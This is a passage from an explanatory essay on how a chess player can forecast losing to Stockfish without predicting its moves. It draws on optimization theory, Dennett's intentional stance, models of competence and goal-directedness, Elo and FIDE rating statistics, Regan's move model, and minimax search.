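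A common reply is that gravity can't plan. A chess player can give up a queen to force checkmate, but water doesn't flow uphill to reach a lower place later. A contributor to a later discussion of *Aiming at the Target* treats optimization as a hypothesis that needs evidence. We would have evidence that water was optimizing if we saw it avoid small hollows and steer towards the lowest place on Earth. The ability to plan is a real difference, but it doesn't fully explain the forecast, because a player could be very strong without ever making a sacrifice.

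I think the best reply came from another reader, who said that the pinball forecast follows from the probabilities of the individual bounces, but the forecast for Kasparov doesn't follow from the probabilities of his individual moves.

Suppose a simplified machine drops a ball through ten rows of pins, and the ball goes left or right at each row. All 1,024 possible paths end at the bottom. If we imitated this machine by choosing left or right at random using the forecaster's probabilities, the ball would reach the bottom just as reliably. But a player who imitated Kasparov by choosing moves this way would lose.

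A third reader thought Yudkowsky's examples were no more mysterious than a thermostat. If you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room, but you can't predict when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. The reader concluded that we can know the result without knowing the actions because the system adjusts its actions to produce the result.

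The thermostat is more like Kasparov than like the pinball. An imitator that switched the heating on and off using the forecaster's probabilities would let the room get too hot or too cold, because it wouldn't respond to the actual temperature. So the forecast requires actions that depend on facts the forecaster doesn't know, but it doesn't require a mind. Yudkowsky could accept this, since he thinks "intelligence" is too narrow a term for these cases and prefers "optimization process", which also covers natural selection.

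Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) accepts that cases like the pinball involve optimization, though only a weak form of it. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations, called the basin of attraction, towards a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so despite disturbances. A ball in a valley meets this definition. If you push it while it is rolling, it will still end up at the bottom.

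Billiard balls bouncing around a table don't meet the definition, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest. A bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle doesn't meet it either. The water starts inside and stays there, so it doesn't move towards a smaller set of configurations, and a molecule placed outside has no tendency to go back in.

In Flint's view, an intelligent agent differs from a ball largely in how many kinds of disturbance it can overcome. A barrier across the valley will stop a rolling ball. If the valley also contains a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the robot can lift the ball over the barrier. In chess, the opponent's moves are the disturbances. Kasparov can adjust to whatever Mr. G plays, so the spectator's forecast doesn't depend on Mr. G's moves either.

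The robot also makes the system more fragile in some ways, since cutting a wire or changing one critical bit of its code could disable it. Every basin of attraction has an edge. A ball placed outside the valley will roll somewhere else, and a friend who leaves too late won't reach the airport in time.

Demski suggests that Yudkowsky's and Flint's ideas of optimization are arguably at opposite ends of a spectrum. Flint describes a system as seen by someone who knows all about it and can predict its path, while Yudkowsky's account suits a forecaster who knows less than the agent does. The club player is clearly at Yudkowsky's end, but Flint's idea of robustness helps to explain why the club player's forecast can be right even when the club player knows so little about the moves.

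Flint also asks how easily a system could acquire a different target. No microscopic change to a ball will make it roll to the top of the valley, but reversing the sign of a few calculations in the robot's code could make the robot carry the ball there. Similarly, if someone reversed the scores that Stockfish gives to positions, it would use the same skill to try to lose. The club player would be no better at predicting its moves, but would expect to win after learning of the change.

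## Dennett's intentional stance and the chess computer

Someone who predicts what a chess program will do by treating it as having a goal and good judgement is taking Dennett's intentional stance. Dennett (1971) introduced the idea in *Intentional Systems* with the example of a person who is playing against a chess computer and wants to predict its next move. This person can take three approaches.

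From the physical stance, the opponent predicts the machine's reply by starting with its exact physical state and using the laws of nature to trace the effects of each input through the circuits. Dennett thought this would work in principle but would be hopelessly laborious for a chess computer. People usually save the physical stance for simple breakdowns, as when they predict that an unplugged computer will do nothing.

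From the design stance, the opponent ignores the physical details and assumes that each part does its job. An opponent who knows the program can work out the computer's reply by following its instructions. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) gives the example of an alarm clock. You can use the time on the dial to predict when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone has filled the clock with liquid helium, you have to go back to the physical stance.

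An opponent who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer works out the most rational move given the computer's goals and information, and predicts that the computer will play it. "Rational" here means only that the program is well designed for its goal.

| Stance | What the opponent assumes | How the opponent predicts the reply | What defeats the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | The machine obeys the laws of nature | By tracing causes through the circuits | Too many details to measure and calculate |
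| Design | Every part does its job | By following the program | A breakdown, or a program too complex to follow |
| Intentional | The machine works and its program chooses well | By finding the most rational move | A breakdown, a flaw in the program, or the opponent's failure to find the move |

According to Dennett, the best chess computers by 1971 were too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was an opponent's best hope of predicting them. He wasn't claiming that the computers really had beliefs. An opponent would make the same predictions whether they spoke of a computer's beliefs or of its stored information.

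In *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010) describe how people move from the physical stance to the design stance, then to the intentional stance, to save effort, and move back when their predictions fail. Kasparov may have needed to move back in 1997, when he looked for a strategy behind a move that one of Deep Blue's designers blamed on a glitch.

Vermaas and colleagues also find an ambiguity in the design stance. It might involve assuming only that a machine's parts have functions, or also that a rational designer gave them those functions. If we assume a designer, we are already taking the intentional stance towards the programmers. A club player could therefore expect to lose to Stockfish because capable people built it to win, without assuming that Stockfish itself wants anything.

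### What remains without the most rational move

In Dennett's example, a person playing a chess computer uses the intentional stance to predict its individual moves, which is what the club player struggles to do against Stockfish. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" for several reasons. The person may not know what information the computer has, such as whether it has the information that they can't see four moves ahead. There may also be no single best move, or the person may be worse than the computer at finding the best one.

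Dennett mentions this last problem only briefly. It was a smaller problem in 1971, when a good human player could still beat any program, but against Stockfish it is the main one.

If the club player can't work out the most rational move, they can still assume that Stockfish will choose well and predict the result from its goal and competence. If Stockfish reaches a position where it can force checkmate, the club player can predict that it will win without seeing how the checkmate works.

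At the start of a game, however, assuming that both players are rational isn't enough to predict the winner. If both were perfectly rational, every game would have the same result, which Shannon thought was probably a draw. To predict that Stockfish will beat the club player, we have to assume that the club player will make mistakes Stockfish can exploit. The forecast depends on how far each player falls short of perfect play.

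### The bottle of wine and the pattern that plays chess

In *True Believers*, Dennett acknowledges that an opponent's moves are usually unpredictable unless they are forced. But he says that perhaps only half a dozen of the many legal moves in a typical position have any merit, so the intentional stance narrows the options considerably.

If we narrow Shannon's typical 30 legal moves to six, we need 2.6 yes-or-no answers to identify the next move instead of 4.9. But six possibilities at each of 40 turns still make about 10³¹ sequences. To narrow the moves, the predictor must also recognise which ones are reasonable, and a much stronger player may choose one the predictor has dismissed.

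Dennett thinks the intentional stance is more reliable for less detailed predictions. We can't use it to predict exactly what a stock trader will buy or sell, but we might be very confident that the trader won't buy shares in utilities today.

Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who can calculate the movement of every particle. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. The caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon arrive with two people, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating details such as how the car will slow down at an intersection five miles away to avoid a collision, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

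The human predicts the destination without knowing the route, like the passenger on the way to the airport. This example also has no opponent, since nobody is trying to stop the wine from reaching the house.

In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett describes a chess player built in the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game runs on a grid of cells, each either on or off. At every step, a cell turns or stays on if exactly three of its neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns or stays off. Anyone who knows the current pattern can use this rule to calculate the next one exactly.

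Large enough patterns in the Game of Life can work as general-purpose computers. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing one would need about 10¹³ cells. With cells a millimetre wide, it would fill a screen three kilometres across. Since such a computer could run any chess program, Dennett imagines one playing chess against itself. An observer who recognises that the pattern is playing chess can predict what it will do next by working out White's best move, instead of calculating the state of a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. The prediction can fail if the program plays badly or if stray cells drift in and damage the machine.

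The program is playing itself, so both sides have the same goal and competence. A strong player watching the game could predict many of the moves but would have little reason to expect either side to win, whereas the club player could predict the winner but not the moves.

### Whether a better predictor would need the stance

The Martian example raises the question of whether a player's goals are only a convenience for people who can't calculate enough. The forum essay *Grokking the Intentional Stance* concludes that the only fact about whether something is an agent is how well a given observer can predict it by treating it as one.

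Dennett agrees that we can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but says that whether it succeeds is objective. He imagines a Martian who could predict the exact finger movements a stockbroker makes to order 500 General Motors shares. If the Martian didn't realise that countless other movements would have placed the same order, it would be missing a real pattern.

The same argument applies to chess. Someone who calculated every move of a single game would know that Stockfish was going to win it, but not that Stockfish would also have won if its opponent had chosen another opening. To learn this by calculation, they would have to work through the other games as well. The club player calculates none of these games but expects Stockfish to win them all.

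### The objection that people make mistakes

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, an essay first published 30 years earlier, argues that Dennett relies too heavily on ideal rationality. Dennett had written that when someone doesn't act as we predicted, we first ask whether they lacked some information or had different goals, and only later doubt their rationality. Stich's counterexample is a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little in change. Stich's first thought is that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he wants to cheat him or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents.

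Another of Stich's examples is closer to chess. Oscar, an engineer responsible for stopping dangerous operations at a factory, fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a warning, but nobody could have derived it at the time because the necessary theorem was proved only six months later. We excuse Oscar because we don't expect people to believe everything that follows from what they know.

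An ideally rational chess player would likewise be logically omniscient and play perfectly. Even Stockfish doesn't meet this standard.

Stich finds two responses in Dennett's work. What he calls the hard line keeps the ideal and abandons the intentional stance when someone falls too far short of it. The soft line allows for imperfect agents, with specific limits on memory or reasoning, and uses evidence to find which limits give the best predictions. Stich prefers the soft line but finds neither satisfactory.

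Stich quotes a chess comparison that Dennett used to express doubts about the soft line. Dennett wrote that building a permitted amount of error into a theory of belief would be like adding a rule that a game with up to a certain number of illegal moves still counts as legal. The comparison seems misplaced to me, because a blunder is a legal move, so we can allow for blunders when predicting a game without changing what counts as chess.

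One defence of the ideal is that evolution would have favoured creatures with true beliefs. Stich answers that evolution favours useful beliefs, which may be false. An animal that falls ill after eating one food may be better off avoiding everything similar, even if most of it is harmless. Stich (1985) also rejects philosophical arguments that no experiment could show people to be irrational. We don't need such a general argument for a chess program, since we can test how often it wins.

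### Predicting an opponent's mistakes

The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that chess players also predict their opponents' mistakes. A player might leave a pawn undefended, expecting the opponent to take it and overlook the trap. This prediction relies on the opponent's goal of winning and belief that the pawn is free, but also on the opponent failing to find the best move.

Dennett accepted that people make such predictions. In a footnote that Stich quotes, he imagines someone saying of an opponent, "He'll forget all about your knight after you move the queen." Dennett attributed these predictions to rough generalisations about human weaknesses. He thought the predictions would become design-stance or physical-stance predictions if we could support them rigorously.

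His broader answer is that rationality is only a starting assumption. Dennett writes that we begin with a high opinion of a chess computer and lower it as we find flaws in its play. *Real Patterns* adds that a pattern can be worth betting on even if it is often wrong. Dennett imagines two people betting on the same series of data. Jones uses a simple pattern and allows for many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one that makes fewer. If Jones is right 75% of the time and Brown 95%, at even odds Jones makes an average profit of 50 cents per dollar bet and Brown makes 90. Jones will still earn more overall if the simpler method lets him place more than 1.8 times as many bets of the same size.

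A club player can predict that they will lose to Stockfish without knowing which mistakes they will make. They only need to know that they will probably make enough to lose. Predicting a particular mistake requires knowing what the player making it tends to overlook.

A weak player may not be able to tell when a strong player has made a mistake. If Stockfish gives up a pawn for no apparent reason, a club player can't easily tell whether the move is bad or just too deep to understand. Noticing that Stockfish has lost a game is much easier, so the club player must estimate its competence mainly from its results.

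### Putting yourself in the other player's place

Stich thinks that when we attribute beliefs to other people, we compare them with ourselves rather than with an ideal. This explains why we easily understand someone who gets a sum wrong but struggle to understand someone whose reasoning is very unlike our own.

His view is close to simulation theory, which the philosophers Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman developed in the 1980s. According to this theory, we predict what others will do by imagining ourselves in their situation and using our own decision-making to see what we would choose. Gordon noted in 1986 that chess players report imagining the board from the other side and deciding what they would play there.

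Imagining ourselves in another player's place cannot be our only way to predict others, because it limits our predictions to our own skill. A club player who imagined being Stockfish would predict the moves they would play themselves. Over a whole game, they would be playing both sides at their own level and should expect to win about as often as they lost, yet they actually expect Stockfish to win.

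A weaker player is easier to simulate than a stronger one. A club player can predict that a beginner will miss a threat by imagining how the position would look to someone who hadn't noticed it. But the club player can't imagine noticing something they have missed themselves. Spending longer on the position or moving the pieces on a spare board would help somewhat.

A simulation theorist could say that the club player imagines always finding the best move and concludes that they would win. This gives the right forecast, but it relies on the belief that Stockfish finds such good moves, which the club player must have learned from something other than their own decision-making.

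### Putting a number on competence

We can assume that a player is more likely to choose better moves, instead of assuming perfect rationality. One common rule makes a move's probability proportional to e^(β × value), where e is about 2.718 and β (beta) represents the player's competence. When β is zero, the player chooses at random, and as β increases, the player chooses the best move more often.

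Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum used this rule in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). They showed people animations of a figure moving through simple mazes and asked where it was going. Their model inferred the figure's likely goal from its steps, on the assumption that it usually took good steps towards that goal. The model's inferences closely matched people's judgements.

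If a player is choosing between three moves that give an 80%, 60% and 20% chance of winning, then under the rule the player will choose the best move 71% of the time when β is 5 and 98% of the time when β is 20. A more competent player is therefore easier to predict, as long as the forecaster knows how good each move is.

A club player watching Stockfish usually doesn't know this. In the earlier example, exactly one of three moves wins, and the forecaster gives A a 60% chance of being that move, B 30% and C 10%. Suppose a winning move has a value of 1 and a losing move 0, and the player's choices follow the rule.

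| Competence (β) | Chance that the player finds the winning move | Forecaster's probability that the player chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 79% | 51% |
| 5 | 99% | 59% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% |

The bottom row represents the expert who always finds the winning move. A less competent player is less likely to win and harder to predict.

Demski's idea of Vingean agency sets a minimum for the forecast. Here the forecaster would choose A and win 60% of the time, so the forecaster should give at least a 60% chance of winning to any player who knows everything the forecaster knows and uses it at least as well.

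The rule can also mislead. Suppose the undefended pawn in an example like Fodor's is bait, and taking it loses the game. The rule treats taking the pawn as unlikely because the move has a very low value, but the player who set the trap thinks it is likely. To fix this, we have to use the value that the opponent *thinks* the move has. We can't infer which dangers a player will overlook from a single number for competence.

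We also need to know the player's goal, because a player who keeps losing might be weak or might be trying to lose. A negative β describes a player who tends to choose the worst moves, as Stockfish would if someone reversed its scores.

### Testing whether something is best predicted as an agent

We can take the intentional stance towards anything, but it is only useful if it improves our predictions. Dennett jokes that the lectern in his lecture room might believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there, which would explain why it never moves. But we already knew the lectern would stay put, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

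*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that we should speak of beliefs and desires only when they unify events that otherwise have little in common. A thermostat wouldn't qualify. Stockfish is a better candidate, since its goal of winning connects a queen sacrifice in one game with a quiet king move in another.

Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg turned this kind of comparison into a calculation in *Agents and Devices* (2018). They described a device by how it responds to each input, and an agent by what it is trying to achieve. They used Bayes' rule to work out which description was more likely given the system's behaviour, and demonstrated the method on objects moving around a small grid.

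Evidence that a chess player is an agent rather than a random device can build up quickly. As a simplified example, suppose a player finds the only winning move out of 20 legal moves in each of ten positions. An agent that finds the winning move 90% of the time would do this with a probability of about 35%. A device that chooses at random would do it with a probability of about one in 10 trillion. The observations therefore favour the agent by about 3.6 trillion to one.

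But this rules out only one kind of device. The observer could also consider a device that runs Stockfish's exact code. If the observer can calculate what that device would do, this model might predict every move. It would eventually do better than the agent model, which sometimes gets moves wrong. As in Dennett's example of the two bettors, the more accurate description might also be much harder to use.

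In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), Matt MacDermott and colleagues measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a goal than by guessing at random. They use a version of the noisy-choice rule with the best-fitting level of competence. A player who always makes the single best of 20 moves scores 4.3 yes-or-no answers per move, while a random mover scores zero. If five of the 20 moves are equally good and the player picks among them at random, the score falls to two. If every move wins, even the best player scores zero, because knowing the goal doesn't help us predict the choice.

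This measure requires knowing how good each move is, which the club player usually can't work out. It also doesn't assess predictions of the result, where knowing Stockfish's goal helps the club player most.

*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, instead proposes testing whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different consequences. For example, if the rules of chess changed so that the checkmated player won, a person would start trying to get checkmated. An ordinary copy of Stockfish would play as before until someone changed its program, even though it pursues checkmate very effectively under the normal rules.

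Competence also differs from how hard a system tries. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues compared how well AI models did a whole task with how well they could do its individual parts. Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. Similarly, a chess player might be able to find a winning move but not bother to look for it. To predict whether this player will win, we need to know how well they actually play, which may be worse than how well they could play.

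## Predicting the result from past results

The third account treats the club player's forecast as a statistical prediction, which needs only the record of past games. Chess suits this kind of prediction because a rating reduces each player's record to a single number.

The physicist Arpad Elo began developing his rating system in 1959, when he chaired a US Chess Federation committee reviewing the one it already had. Elo (1978), in *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present*, treats rating a player as a measurement problem, like weighing an object against a standard. His system converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score, with a win counting as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If a player leads an opponent by D points, the usual formula is:

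expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−0.5)), or about 0.76. Each extra 400 points multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

| Lead in rating points | Ratio of expected scores | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 0.91 |
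| 800 | 100 to 1 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 316 to 1 | 0.997 |

The club player's original forecast gives Stockfish an expected score of 0.997, which corresponds to a lead of about 1,000 points.

The formula has no terms for moves, goals or beliefs, so someone who had never seen a chessboard could use it. They could also use it to tell Kasparov from Yudkowsky's imitator, because the two players' results would differ greatly after a few dozen games.

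The formula also applies to players who have never met. If A is rated 400 points above B and B is rated 400 above C, A should score 0.99 against C. This assumes that strength can be measured on a single scale, which would be wrong if C had a style that A handled badly. It also requires a chain of games connecting the players, and no such chain links the engines on CCRL's list to human club players.

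### Expected scores and draws

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so a score of 0.76 doesn't necessarily mean a 76% chance of winning. A player can score 0.76 per game by winning 76 games out of 100 and losing 24, or by winning 52 and drawing 48. *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* describes a player with a 400-point lead as ten times more likely to win than the opponent, which is exact only if there are no draws.

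Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used 7.67 million games to estimate separate chances of a win, a draw and a loss. According to his formulas, a player rated 1900 with White against one rated 1700 wins 68% of the time, draws 20% and loses 12%. For a 2500 player with White against a 2300 player, the figures are 60%, 33% and 7%. (One of his captions gives 69%, 17% and 13% for the stronger pair, but those numbers fit the weaker pair much better.)

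The expected scores are nearly the same, at 0.78 and 0.76, but the stronger pair draws far more often. So to predict the chance of a win, we need to know how strong the players are as well as the gap between them.

### Updating a rating after a game

In its rating regulations, FIDE (2023) updates a player's rating by comparing the actual score with the expected score:

change in rating = K × (actual score − expected score)

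K determines how quickly ratings change. It is 40 for new players, 20 for most others below 2400, and 10 for players who have reached 2400. An 1800 player with a K of 20 has an expected score of 0.24 against a 2000 player. The 1800 player gains 15.2 points for a win and 5.2 for a draw, and loses 4.8 for a loss. A win earns the same number of points whether it comes from a sacrifice or from the opponent leaving a queen undefended.

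Players whose ratings are too low tend to score better than expected, which raises their ratings until their expected and actual scores match. This can take a while. Regan (2015), in *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, points out that 100 games a year is a lot even for a professional, whereas a good election poll often needs 1,200 responses. If two equal players played 100 games without draws, luck alone would typically move the score by about five percentage points, or about 35 rating points.

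### How well the formula fits real games

Jeff Sonas, a consultant who has studied the rating system for FIDE, found that it exaggerated the differences between players. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements* (2024), he reports that players with a 200-point lead scored 68% over the previous five years, while the rating formula predicts 76%. The formula predicts 68% for a lead of about 130 points.

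The problem grew over time. According to *FIDE Mathematician Proposes Changes To Improve Rating Accuracy*, players with a 400-point rating lead scored 87% in 2008–2012 but 79% in 2021–2023. The problem was also worse among weaker players. *Should These Quantities Be Linear* (2023) notes that in 2008–2012, every shortfall of more than three percentage points involved at least one player rated under 2000.

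Sonas mainly blamed the way FIDE calculated new players' first ratings. Many new players were young and improving, and their first ratings were too low. They took points from the established players they beat, and those players then took points from others. Among players rated between 1000 and 2000, differences in performance were only about 60% as large as differences in rating.

In March 2024, FIDE moved everyone in this range 40% of the way towards 2000, so a player rated 1000 went up to 1400 and a player rated 1500 to 1700. FIDE also now includes two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 when it calculates a player's first rating.

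Milvang's results suggest how the corrected ratings might perform. He used games from January 2016 to April 2023 but adjusted the ratings of players below 2000 in a similar way. Averaged over games with White and Black, his formulas give a player with a 200-point lead about 76% when the players' average rating is 1700, and 73% when it is 2300. This doesn't test the ratings FIDE has published since the change, because Milvang chose his adjustment to correct the old ones.

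These errors do little to weaken the statistical account. Higher-rated players still scored better than their opponents, but by less than the formula predicted. A forecaster who noticed that players with a 200-point lead were scoring 68% could predict 68% next time without knowing why. People have also looked for better formulas. In 2011, ChessBase reported that 189 teams had entered a contest to find the rating method that best predicted results.

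### Very large rating gaps

The club player's forecast depends on the far end of the curve, where there is less evidence because opponents 1,000 points apart seldom meet. FIDE uses a table that differs slightly from the usual formula, giving an expected score of 0.92 for a 400-point lead and rounding the score up to 1.00 for leads above 735 points, where the formula gives about 0.99.

When updating most players' ratings, FIDE treats any gap of more than 400 points as exactly 400. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* explains that a grandmaster with a K-factor of 10 could therefore gain at least 0.8 points from every win, however weak the opponent. According to Hindustan Times' *Triggered by Nakamura's desperate attempt, what does FIDE's rating system change mean* (2025), the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800.

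Since 1 October 2025, FIDE has used the full rating gap for players rated 2650 or above. One of these players with a K of 10 now gains nothing for beating someone rated 750 points lower and loses five points for a draw. *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025) reports that Nakamura then scored 5.5 out of 6 at an event in Canada and lost 3.4 points.

The 400-point limit still applies to everyone else. FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, said that grandmasters rated between 2500 and 2650 mostly play in large open tournaments and shouldn't suffer from the change. The limit is therefore a decision about how to treat players, not a forecast. If the club player used the limit to predict a game against Stockfish, they would expect to score 8%, which is far too optimistic.

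### How small advantages add up

A rating gap doesn't explain why the stronger player wins so reliably. One possible explanation is that small advantages accumulate over many moves.

Suppose the stronger player's moves are slightly better on average, but the difference varies randomly from turn to turn. If the differences follow a bell-shaped curve and their average is a quarter of their standard deviation (a measure of spread), the stronger player makes the better move on about 60% of turns.

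Over 40 turns, an advantage of 0.25 standard deviations per turn adds up to 10 times the standard deviation of a single turn. The random differences partly cancel out, so their spread grows only with the square root of the number of turns, to √40, or about 6.3 times that of a single turn. The total advantage is about 1.6 times the total spread, so the stronger player comes out ahead in about 94% of games.

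| Turns | Total advantage | Total random spread | Stronger player ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 60% |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 79% |
| 40 | 10 | 6.3 | 94% |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 99% |

A forecaster can use this model without knowing any of the moves, as long as they know which player is better and by roughly how much. They can learn both from past results.

The model assumes that luck on one turn is independent of luck on the next. *London Calling* (2018), which describes Regan's model, treats a player's decisions as largely independent because players often have to revise their plans from one turn to the next. But a tired player might play badly all day. If the luck on any two turns had a correlation of 0.1, the stronger player would be ahead after 40 turns in only about 76% of games.

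The model also ignores draws and assumes that the player with the better total wins, although in a real game one blunder can outweigh 39 good moves.

apriiori, in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality*, discusses a story in which a character compares a rating gap to many small differences in skill that mostly point the same way. apriiori objects that players also influence which positions they reach. A player short of time might accept a position that an engine considers half a pawn worse if the opponent will find it harder to play. Results reflect this skill, but adding up engine scores for each move may count it as a mistake.

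### Regan's model of individual moves

Moves provide much more data than results. In a hundred games of 40 moves each, a player makes 4,000 decisions but gets only 100 results. Regan's model of move probabilities uses these decisions.

Let x be how far a move falls short of the best one in a strong engine's evaluation, measured in pawns and adjusted for the overall position. As *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* explains, the model then calculates:

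z = (x/s)^c

The parameter s measures how sensitive the player is to small differences between moves, and c measures how consistently the player avoids large mistakes. Stronger players have a lower s or a higher c. If the best move has probability p, each other move has probability p^(e^z), where p is the value that makes all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose there are three legal moves, and the second and third fall short of the best by 0.1 and 0.4. A player with an s of 0.1 and a c of 0.5 would choose them with probabilities of about 65%, 31% and 4%. If s rises to 0.2, the probabilities become about 57%, 32% and 10%. In Regan's data, players rated about 2050 have an s of 0.13 to 0.14, and even the best players have an s above 0.06.

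Regan chooses s and c so that the model matches how often the players in a sample of games chose the engine's first move and how far their moves fell short of it on average. The model should therefore predict their overall error rate in similar games fairly well.

Predicting the next move is harder. The original model always gives the engine's best move the highest probability, so its top prediction is the same for a beginner as for a world champion. In 26,450 positions from games between players rated about 2050, the players chose the engine's best move only 47% of the time.

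Regan later tried to predict which mistakes players would find tempting. He added a measure of whether a move looks good early in an engine's search but worse later, as a trap might. The new model matched many totals closely. But in one position that occurred in 911 games, it gave almost no chance to a rook move that 94 players chose.

He compares this to timing runners with a box of broken stopwatches, each stuck at a different time. The spread of times on the watches might match the spread of the runners' times, even though none of the watches timed a runner. Similarly, a model can predict how often players make mistakes but be little help in predicting the next mistake.

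The model also needs an engine that is stronger than the player. Regan is glad that engines are much better than the best humans, because this lets them provide huge amounts of reliable analysis. A club player without an engine can't calculate the probabilities. To apply the method to Stockfish, they would need a stronger engine or a copy of Stockfish with more time per move.

### Whether ratings presuppose goals

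The rating formula doesn't include players' goals, but one could argue that ratings predict results only because nearly everyone in the rated games is trying to win. Max Euwe, then FIDE's president, wrote in his introduction to Elo's book that chess players "do their best". FIDE rates games played under its own rules and can exclude a game for fair-play reasons.

apriiori tests this idea by imagining a society in which players compete to use the most interesting strategies. One famous player chooses every move according to the digits of π. A member of this society asks whether their skill, or at least their "winning propensity", can be quantified.

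A player's tendency to win seems easier to measure than their skill. The π player would lose most games against any sensible opponent, and a rating based on those games would correctly predict more losses. But the rating wouldn't show how well this player could play if they tried. A rating would also predict the results of Shannon's random mover, which has no goal.

A rating can therefore predict results without reference to a goal, but only if future games resemble past ones, and we can't tell from the rating alone when they will. If an engine starts without one of its rooks, its record in ordinary games is no longer a good guide, but we have to know enough about chess to see why.

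Knowing a player's goals can also help us notice when their record is misleading. Suppose a strong player loses games on purpose to lower their rating, then enters a tournament for weaker players because it offers a large cash prize. Their rating predicts a poor result, but anyone who knows the plan would expect them to do well.

The same is true if someone reverses Stockfish's scores so that it tries to lose, because its rating would still predict a win. With a K of 10, the rating could fall by at most 10 points a game, so it would take at least 100 losses to drop by 1,000 points. A club player who hadn't heard about the change would also predict the first game wrong, and would have to learn from the results that Stockfish had changed.

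## Predicting a player from how it works

The last of the four accounts bases the forecast on a mechanistic model, a description of the player's parts and steps. Someone with such a model can work out what Stockfish would do with a hundredth of its usual thinking time, or after a programmer changed how it values a knight, by changing the relevant part and following the steps again. A rating isn't enough to predict either. Dennett's opponent, who predicts what a chess computer will do from the design stance by following its program, uses a mechanistic model.

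### A two-move search by hand

An engine needs an evaluation and a search. The evaluation scores a position without looking ahead, and a score of +1 means an advantage worth roughly one pawn. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) explain in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that Stockfish 8, an older version of the Stockfish engine, combined separate scores for features such as material, piece mobility and king safety. Recent versions use a small neural network, a program whose many numerical settings come from training rather than from a programmer.

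Suppose the engine can move a knight, capture a pawn with its queen or move a rook. The opponent has three replies to each move, and the engine scores the position after each reply.

| Engine's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | +0.5 | +0.3 | +2.0 | +0.3 |
| Queen takes pawn | −8.0 | skipped | skipped | −8.0 or lower |
| Rook move | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.4 | +0.4 |

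The engine chooses by a rule called minimax. It assumes that the opponent will pick the reply with the lowest score, so it plays the move whose lowest score is highest, which here is the rook move. *AlphaZe∗∗*, a paper on game-playing programs, says minimax was the dominant approach to games like chess before 2017.

The engine skipped two positions by using a shortcut called alpha-beta pruning. After examining the knight move, it had a move worth at least +0.3. The first reply to the queen's capture takes the queen and leaves the engine at −8.0. The engine can ignore the other two replies because the opponent can always choose the first one. Pruning never changes the score of the best move. A search with 30 legal moves at every turn and two moves by each side has 810,000 final positions, but if the engine happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to score only 1,799 of them.

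We can now predict what the engine would do if we changed a part of it. If it scored each position straight after its own move, without considering replies, the queen's capture would score highest because it wins a pawn. The engine would play it and lose its queen. If a programmer instead added 0.2 to the score whenever the knight stood on its new square, the knight move's lowest score would rise from +0.3 to +0.5, and the engine would play it instead of the rook move.

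Reversing the sign of every score can leave the engine's move unchanged. Suppose the two skipped positions were worth +1.0 and +1.2. After the reversal, the lowest score is −2.0 after the knight move, −1.2 after the capture and −0.9 after the rook move, so the engine still moves the rook. A forecaster who knew only that the engine was now trying to lose would probably expect it to give away its queen. But the search now treats the opponent as trying to lose too, and such an opponent would refuse to take the queen.

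### Running a copy of the engine

A novice who doesn't know how the knight moves can find out exactly what Stockfish will play by running the same version with the same settings on the same position. The two copies will choose the same move if both search to the same fixed depth on a single processor, starting with nothing stored in memory.

This can fail in a real game because engines usually play against a clock. Stockfish searches one move deep, then two, and so on, and plays the best move it has found when its time runs out. A copy on a slower computer may not search as deeply in the same time. In the invented position, an engine that stopped after searching one move deep would take the pawn, while one that finished searching two moves deep would move the rook.

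A copy of an engine can also fail to predict its moves when the engine divides its search among several processors. The processors share a memory of positions they have already scored, and tiny differences in timing affect which result arrives first. The same engine may therefore choose different moves on two runs, even on the same computer. Some programs also choose moves at random on purpose. In AlphaZero's training games, according to McGrath and colleagues, the program drew its first 30 half-moves at random, with higher probability for the moves its search favoured. A copy would need the same random numbers to reproduce those moves reliably.

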